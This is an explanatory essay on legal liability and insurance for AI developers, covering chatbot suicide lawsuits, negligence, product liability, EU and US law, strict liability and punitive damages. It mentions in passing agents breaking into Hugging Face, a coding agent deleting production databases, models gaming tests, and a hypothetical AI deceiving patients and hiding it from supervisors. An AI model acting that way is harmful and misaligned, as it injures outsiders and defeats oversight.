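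Real juries won't see figures this neat. Judges normally ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, and P has to be something such a company could have estimated at the time. But the formula shows that the two sides will argue mostly about how much the company would have found in the extra month.

It also shows why haste may not be a plaintiff's best argument. The plaintiff chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and will do better with a cheap one. The Raines argue that ChatGPT should automatically end conversations in which users discuss methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, as Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, recounts. Acting on a flag that the system has already raised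 costs far less than delaying a launch. (It isn't free, because false alarms would cut off some people who were using the chatbot to look for help.)

### Proving haste

Still, the Raines and later plaintiffs emphasize the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Google planned to unveil Gemini on 14 May 2024, and the plaintiffs allege that Altman ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The Raines allege that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the death of a 24-year-old, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. Both cases rely on an OpenAI employee's remark that the company planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

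The remark comes from a Washington Post article of July 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous newspaper quotation is of little use at trial. The plaintiffs will want the employee to testify and the test plan from before the date moved. A lawsuit lets them demand such documents.

OpenAI's testing periods seem to have become shorter after GPT-4o too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That could be a complete defence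 if the automated tests find what the slower ones found, and the GPT-4 tester's experience is a reason to check whether they do.

Warnings from staff can show that managers knew what safety work they were giving up. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the Raines allege Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to a press release from Tech Justice Law, the Raines' lawyers also expect to submit evidence that the safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, quit over it. Sutskever did leave the week of the release, but he had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier, so his departure proves little unless he explains it under oath.

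If a developer breaks its own safety framework, a plaintiff can use that as further evidence. Courts generally let a jury consider a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard, partly because companies would write weaker rules if the law held them to every one. Breaches of a framework are also hard to use as proof of haste, since frameworks rarely set a minimum testing period. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

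Rivals' practices are also evidence, and a developer will usually argue that it tested for about as long as everyone else. Such a comparison helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because Walters had no evidence that it had taken less care than a reasonable company would, while OpenAI's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing errors. But a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, though most tugs didn't carry them. If competition has pushed every AI developer into testing for too little time, that is not a defence. Developers' frameworks could help a jury decide what is reasonable. Twelve companies published or updated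 one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Plaintiffs generally can't use improvements a company makes after an accident to prove that it had been negligent. Federal and California courts both have this rule, which is meant to keep companies from being afraid to fix things. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident is therefore poor evidence of negligence, even though it looks like an admission. California makes an exception for strict product liability claims.

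### Causation

Causation is probably the weakest part of the argument from haste. More weeks of testing in spring 2024 would have helped Adam Raine only if the tests had exposed the danger and OpenAI had then fixed it. According to Tech Policy Press, the Raines infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although vulnerable people tend to have long conversations with it. If they are right, OpenAI was probably careless, but another two months of testing with isolated prompts might not have exposed the danger.

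The staff who complained about the schedule may have been testing for risks other than the one in the Raines' case. OpenAI's preparedness team, which acknowledged that the process was squeezed, checked whether GPT-4o could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, persuade people, or act autonomously. The Raines will have to show that the original schedule included tests of long conversations with distressed users, or that a careful company's schedule would have.

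Longer tests may not find much. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A defendant can therefore argue that delaying release would have been pointless. A plaintiff can reply that if tests before launch are unreliable, a careful company would release the model slowly and monitor it closely.

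GPT-4o had been out for eleven months when Adam died, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to correct a rushed launch. His parents also complain about what OpenAI did in those months. Orlins, whose newsletter openly sides with the families, writes that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of forbidden content in February 2025, and that the share of Adam's chats about self-harm then rose tenfold. A jury could find OpenAI liable for that change without deciding whether the launch was too fast.

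Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that the difficulty is more general because an agent's behaviour is random, changes with its user and adapts to new settings, so nobody can reliably trace a harm to one human decision. They would replace the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault compensation schemes. In the cases so far, though, the record of what happened is unusually good. ChatGPT keeps every word of a conversation, and investigators could read the messages that the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged. But these records don't show what would have happened with more care.

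### Defective products

A product liability claim avoids some of these problems because it concerns the product rather than its makers' conduct. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs have an easier path in California, where they can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, plaintiffs can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

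A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger that it knew about or that scientists could have discovered. Plaintiffs do not have to prove haste for any of these claims, but it still matters to a jury. If engineers proposed a safety feature and managers dropped it to save time, that is excellent proof that an alternative design existed.

These rules apply only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. Traditionally, a product is a tangible thing. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms they had picked relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them more like a compass than like a book. A chatbot has some qualities of a book and some of a chart.

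The first important ruling on chatbots was in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

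OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. It made that argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

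### Where the cases stand

*Garcia* will not resolve the question. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

*Raine* has become part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of them, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a court accepts that argument, the plaintiffs may not need the Hand formula, because breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence in California. But the ban covers only deliberate aid or encouragement, which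 is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs.

The proceeding has moved slowly. In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No jury had returned a verdict in a chatbot death case by early December. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling the model the plaintiffs complain about for some time and has since released many others.

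On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state suing under consumer law usually doesn't have to prove that a particular shortcut caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

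Juries have decided cases about related technologies. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was relying on Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and ordered it to pay about $243m, including $200m in punitive damages. In California a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor through the design of their platforms. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn that verdict, and Meta said it expected an appeal to succeed, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Both cases suggest that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for its design even when a user's behaviour contributed to the harm.

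### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output because users have a right to receive speech. Judge Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She rejected the defence for the motion she was deciding but left room for the company to raise it again with more evidence. The Indian Express and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describe the ruling as a rejection of the defence.

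The judge in the social media case instead distinguished design features from content. She held that the First Amendment did not protect the companies from liability for harm caused by design features, Mondaq explains. This distinction works well for endless scrolling but less well for a chatbot whose alleged defect is that it agrees with suicidal people, because the agreement consists of words.

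Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes it as generally acknowledged that the law doesn't cover generative AI, since the company's own model helps produce the content. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots. That report seems premature, because Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and in October 2026 The Indian Express still described whether the law applies in a second case as an open question.

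The two defences are also hard to combine, because Section 230 requires the words to be somebody else's, while the free speech argument is stronger if they are the company's own. Neither defence is much help to a developer whose agent breaks into a server.

### Unforeseeable behaviour and other people's choices

Arguing that an AI system's behaviour was unprecedented is a limited defence, because courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the exact way it happened usually doesn't matter. OpenAI was telling agents to hack, without the usual safeguards, after some had already reached the internet when they should not have. An attack on an outsider was a fairly obvious risk of doing that, even if OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would build a message board. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University quoted in the Indian Express, thinks that existing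 doctrines can easily handle an AI-powered medical device but will have to adapt to fully autonomous agents.

When a person chooses to commit the final harmful act, the defendant will argue that the choice breaks the chain of causation. Courts long treated suicide this way, with exceptions for people whom the defendant's conduct had left unable to resist the impulse. A crime by a third party can also break the chain, unless it was foreseeable. OpenAI relies on this rule in the Florida State suits, where, Field reports, it argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. That argument is good if ChatGPT only gave the gunman facts he could have found in a library, but weaker if a plaintiff can show that the chatbot encouraged him.

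OpenAI made a similar argument about Adam Raine in November 2025. According to Orlins, it said that he was under 18 and used ChatGPT without his parents' consent, that he got around its safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The referrals could persuade a jury that the company took some care. The terms of use help OpenAI less, because product law holds a maker responsible for misuse it could foresee, and a rule against teenagers using ChatGPT without permission suggests that OpenAI foresaw they would. A jury can also divide the blame, as the Miami jury did when it assigned two-thirds to the driver.

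### Losses that are only financial

A plaintiff who has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage generally can't recover the loss through a negligence claim. Judges adopted this rule because financial losses can spread without any obvious limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood.

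The rule could matter more to an AI agent's victims than any argument about speech. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in and secure its systems, and it may have lost customers. A court could easily treat all of these as purely economic losses, though deleted or corrupted data might count as damaged property. Victims can also sue under federal hacking law, but it applies to intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. So even a plainly careless developer might owe its corporate victims very little. Customers could claim under their contracts, but Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it.

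### The European Union's new rules

The EU has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault.

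A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The rules of proof matter most for a case about haste. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. American plaintiffs can already demand such evidence, but claimants in many European countries had little ability to do so. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective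 and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

The presumption most generous to claimants applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or its causal role is likely, and the company must disprove it. This would greatly help a family in the Raines' position, which would no longer have to reconstruct exactly what a longer test would have found, although GPT-4o itself is too old for the new rules. The company can still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. A rushed developer would find the defence hard to use, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not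 on what the company looked for.

The directive has large gaps as well. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face would get nothing. People can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data not used for professional purposes. The OpenAI research model that carried out most of the attack was also never put on the market.

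The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of the gap. It would have helped people and companies who sue over somebody's fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and by creating a presumption that the fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by AI in Europe therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

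### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It would rule out the argument OpenAI is making in Florida. It would also count financial injury as harm, which would help victims whom the economic loss rule now excludes. Developers could not use contract terms to escape liability, and a deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as a developer.

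Senator Marsha Blackburn used a similar scheme in a much longer discussion draft in March 2026. Her draft would not require a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", and it would end Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm their AI agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties such as Hugging Face have the most to gain, because they have no contract with the developer and, under current law, may have no negligence claim for their financial losses.

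None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act was introduced but will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

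## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for very large harms

A developer that tested its model as carefully as anyone knew how could still cause a disaster, and under negligence law it would owe the victims nothing. A developer that does owe damages can't pay more than it has. To address the first problem, legal scholars have suggested extending to AI the strict liability that has long applied to blasting with dynamite, which makes those responsible pay for harm even if they were careful. For the second, they have suggested very large punitive damages in cases where the harm was small, or compulsory insurance.

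### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting is the standard example. In 1962 a contractor digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. The garage's owner never tried to prove that the contractor had been careless. New York's highest court decided in *Spano v. Perini* (1969) that he didn't have to, because anyone who blasts must pay for the damage it causes, even if they were careful.

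A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Many courts weigh together the six factors in section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977).

| Factor | Blasting in a city | Training or deploying a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, when people live nearby | Disputed: most uses are harmless, but agents have broken into outside systems |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes | Possibly far greater than from any building site |
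| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Rock and vibration can escape a well-run blast | Probably true of the most capable agents |
| The activity is uncommon | Few people blast | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them |
| The place is unsuitable | A city is worse than a desert | Hardly relevant, since a model can act anywhere online |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Usually not, because cities need tunnels | Disputed |

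The newer *Restatement (Third)* keeps only two requirements. The activity must be uncommon, and it must "create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Anthropic has given him some support on the question of control by conceding that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Weil also thinks negligence will be very hard to prove. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count not building the system as one.

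Weil (2024) also argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability gives companies more reason to do safety research. A company can avoid a finding of negligence by using well-established safety practices, so it gains little in court from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, any method that prevents accidents saves the company money.

Judges have reason to hesitate before imposing strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped it strictly liable, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could use the same argument about the Hugging Face incident, since it has said that better monitoring would have raised the alarm beforehand. Evidence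 that an accident was easy to prevent therefore helps a victim's negligence claim but weakens their argument for strict liability.

Courts have also refused to treat selling handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity, partly because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. A developer whose customer misuses a chatbot would rely on those cases. It could also argue that AI is now in common use. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity can be common even if only one company does it, such as running electricity lines to every building in a town.

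The doctrine fits some AI work better than other work. A developer that removes safeguards from hundreds of agents and tells them to hack is doing something few companies do, and could hurt people who never chose to deal with it. Selling chatbot subscriptions looks much more like an ordinary business. Even if a judge accepted the comparison with blasting, the rule covers only physical harm to people or property, so Hugging Face would still have difficulty recovering the cost of investigating the break-in.

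### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability also does little about a harm so large that no developer could pay for it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging the developer before such a harm occurs. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

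In his main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough willing patients. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2bn, so each patient would receive another $20m.

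A dangerous system might cause several such accidents, and they would have to share the bill. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a 2024 post by Weil, gives this formula for the punitive damages S in one plaintiff's case:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total compensable loss that the developer should expect to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of this injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

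Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a model could cause a $10tn disaster, and a 2% chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the three numbers gives an N of $10bn. If the developer should expect five warning cases, each with a $10m loss and the same connection to the disaster, then CP/CT is one fifth and the punitive damages are $2bn per case. If two of the five accidents had nothing to do with the dangerous tendency, the $10bn would be split among the other three, at about $3.3bn each.

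Weil designed the formula so that a developer gains little by preventing only the embarrassing small accidents. If the developer reduces the expected number of warning cases from five to two without making the disaster less likely, the punitive damages in each remaining case are $5bn. The formula fails if the developer can prevent all the warning cases, or if the worst systems rarely give any warning. With only a 1% chance of a single warning case, the damages in that case would have to be $1tn, which a developer probably couldn't pay. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if warnings are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

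### Constitutional limits

Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement. He believes state courts have the power to do so but thinks legislation is more likely.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages, and neither a state court nor a legislature can override it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145m in punitive damages against an insurer whose customers had received $1m in compensation. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that when the compensation is substantial, an equal amount may be the most a court can award. Applying these guidelines to the five cases above, each with a $10m loss, would remove nearly all of the deterrent.

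| Punitive damages | Each case | All five cases | Share of the $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's formula | $2bn | $10bn | 100% |
| Nine times the compensation | $90m | $450m | 4.5% |
| Equal to the compensation | $10m | $50m | 0.5% |

The Court has allowed exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld $10m in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil's supporters could argue that an AI near miss is similar. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Almost everyone harmed in an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because it applies to the reason for the award as well as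 its size. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty for exposing the public to such a risk, since courts would judge that penalty by different rules.

N is also difficult to estimate. Weil replies that every safety regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. A jury can hear expert evidence about how the system failed. However, his formula requires jurors to estimate the risk as it looked when the developer made its decision, which is hard to do after weeks of testimony about an AI that deceived patients.

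### How insurance could slow a developer

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or raised enough capital to cover itself. He would apply a similar rule to training. A rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to the OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face attack.

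Insurance premiums may do little to discourage a company from rushing. The imaginary company discussed earlier loses $1bn for each month of delay and can reduce its chance of causing harm from 1% to 0.61% with one month's work. If it must carry $50bn of cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, that work would reduce its premium from $500m to about $305m. The company would save about $195m by waiting but lose $1bn, so it would launch without doing the work.

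Refusing cover is much more powerful. If the law forbids an uninsured launch and the insurer won't sign until the tests are finished, the company has to wait, whatever the delay costs. An insurer that agrees earns only a premium but could lose up to $50bn in a disaster, so it has reason to read the test results carefully. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, according to Bloomberg Law. Under a mandate, a clause like that would make the insurer decide whether to cover each new model.

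Exclusions can help too. If a policy doesn't cover agents that run without monitoring, a wealthy developer will want to monitor them. A developer with few assets might not, and then its victims would get nothing. An insurance mandate could protect those victims by making the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the developer afterwards.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else now pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In a December 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. His first condition is that something already makes companies too careless, so that an insurer has something to correct. For AI, he points to the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the cost of safety research that rivals can use for free. He expects insurers to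 help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product hurts them.

The second condition is that the insurer can actually control the risk, and insurers have often failed at this. Some have charged too little in order to win business, or rewarded customers for filling in checklists. Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate that covers routine accidents. He would have a single specialised insurer cover a few large developers, and only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to insist on proper tests. (They might also agree to go easy on one another, since all of them want to launch soon.)

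Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive can't easily refuse its owner, and it brings in no outside money. In October 2025, Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed forming a captive.

### What insurers sell in 2026

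Developers can't buy anything like $50bn of cover. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later, Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, was offering up to $50m per policy for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

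Anthropic first warned in the registration statement for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company cited a possible lack of expertise as well as capacity, and said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites the warning at page 53 of the amended statement of 10 November.

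Companies selling shares routinely list every risk they can think of, as a finance professor said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning is not a forecast. But it matches what insurers say. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, according to *The coverage gap*, an April 2026 newsletter article. They can't absorb thousands of claims at once from a fault in one widely used model. Insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, and that assumption fails when the customers all use the same model.

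Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI in ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and AIG told a state regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed them.

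Other insurers now cover AI explicitly, though often for small sums. A cyber policy with a $5m limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and it might pay nothing if no intruder was involved. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases in nine seconds. Cowbell, an insurer for small and medium-sized businesses, plans to sell a policy from 1 January 2027 covering agents that exceed their authority, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

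These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, so they put only indirect pressure on developers. A hospital that can't insure an agent may decide not to buy it. Before covering a model, insurers often run simulations to see how frequently it makes mistakes, which gives the developer a kind of outside test. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested a more direct threat. He said that if a company had recorded a safety problem internally under the White House accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its directors and officers. That threat might scare executives into fixing safety problems, or into keeping them out of company records.

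### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry had a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act now provides compensation in two tiers. Since January 2024 the operator of a large nuclear plant has had to carry $500m of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158m for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25m a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the second tier comes to about $15bn. The operators owe nothing above that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

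European sums are smaller. The Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly Western European countries, makes a nuclear plant's operator liable for at least €700m. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that public funds provide further tiers of €500m and €300m.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version for AI that would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be strict, and it would be exclusive to the developer, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident. It would also be capped, because he expects premiums for unlimited cover to be unaffordable.

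Someone would have to decide which events count as critical AI occurrences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the category in which operators lose most of their defences. The AI definition could be just as hard for victims to meet.

The best evidence for Trout's proposal is how closely nuclear insurers watch the plants. They send specialised engineers to inspect the plants and make recommendations to the operators. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. Once, after a utility's managers had ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. However, a powerful public regulator was inspecting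 the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

AI developers may also be harder to inspect. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Nuclear engineers know roughly what a safe reactor looks like. Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because he thinks limiting liability is tolerable when a regulator can write rules that keep a plant safe, and nobody can yet write such rules for the most capable AI.

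### Whether a cap is a subsidy

A cap on liability moves the cost of the worst accidents from the developer to the victims or the taxpayer. Tran doubts that public money should support private AI companies in this way, because AI, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Trout defends a cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the cap is well above the company's assets, and the company must insure up to the cap, victims get more than they would without it.

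Trout suggests that a cap far above $200bn would probably not make developers more careful. That argument was stronger in 2024, when developers were worth much less. The imaginary company would wait 3.0 months if it were certain to lose its $900bn of assets, but it wouldn't wait at all if its liability were capped at $200bn. A cap above $900bn would preserve the incentive, but nobody sells that much insurance. So for the richest developers, a cap low enough to insure may also reduce deterrence. Inspections and refusals of cover would have to make up for the lost deterrence.

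Developers could fund part of a higher cap themselves, as nuclear operators do. If five developers each promised to contribute $40bn after a disaster, they would raise $200bn without any outside insurer, and each would have $40bn at stake in its rivals' safety tests. This pool would be harder to run than the nuclear one because AI developers compete with each other, whereas electricity companies in different regions seldom compete for customers and can share safety information more freely. Trout would have the government cover losses too large for any pool, though that brings back the problem of developers that expect a bailout.

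### Small developers

Compulsory insurance costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. Trout accepts that liability makes it harder to enter the industry, but notes research suggesting that only a few companies will develop frontier AI anyway. He also expects a mandate to lower premiums, because careful developers couldn't opt out and leave insurers with only the riskiest ones.

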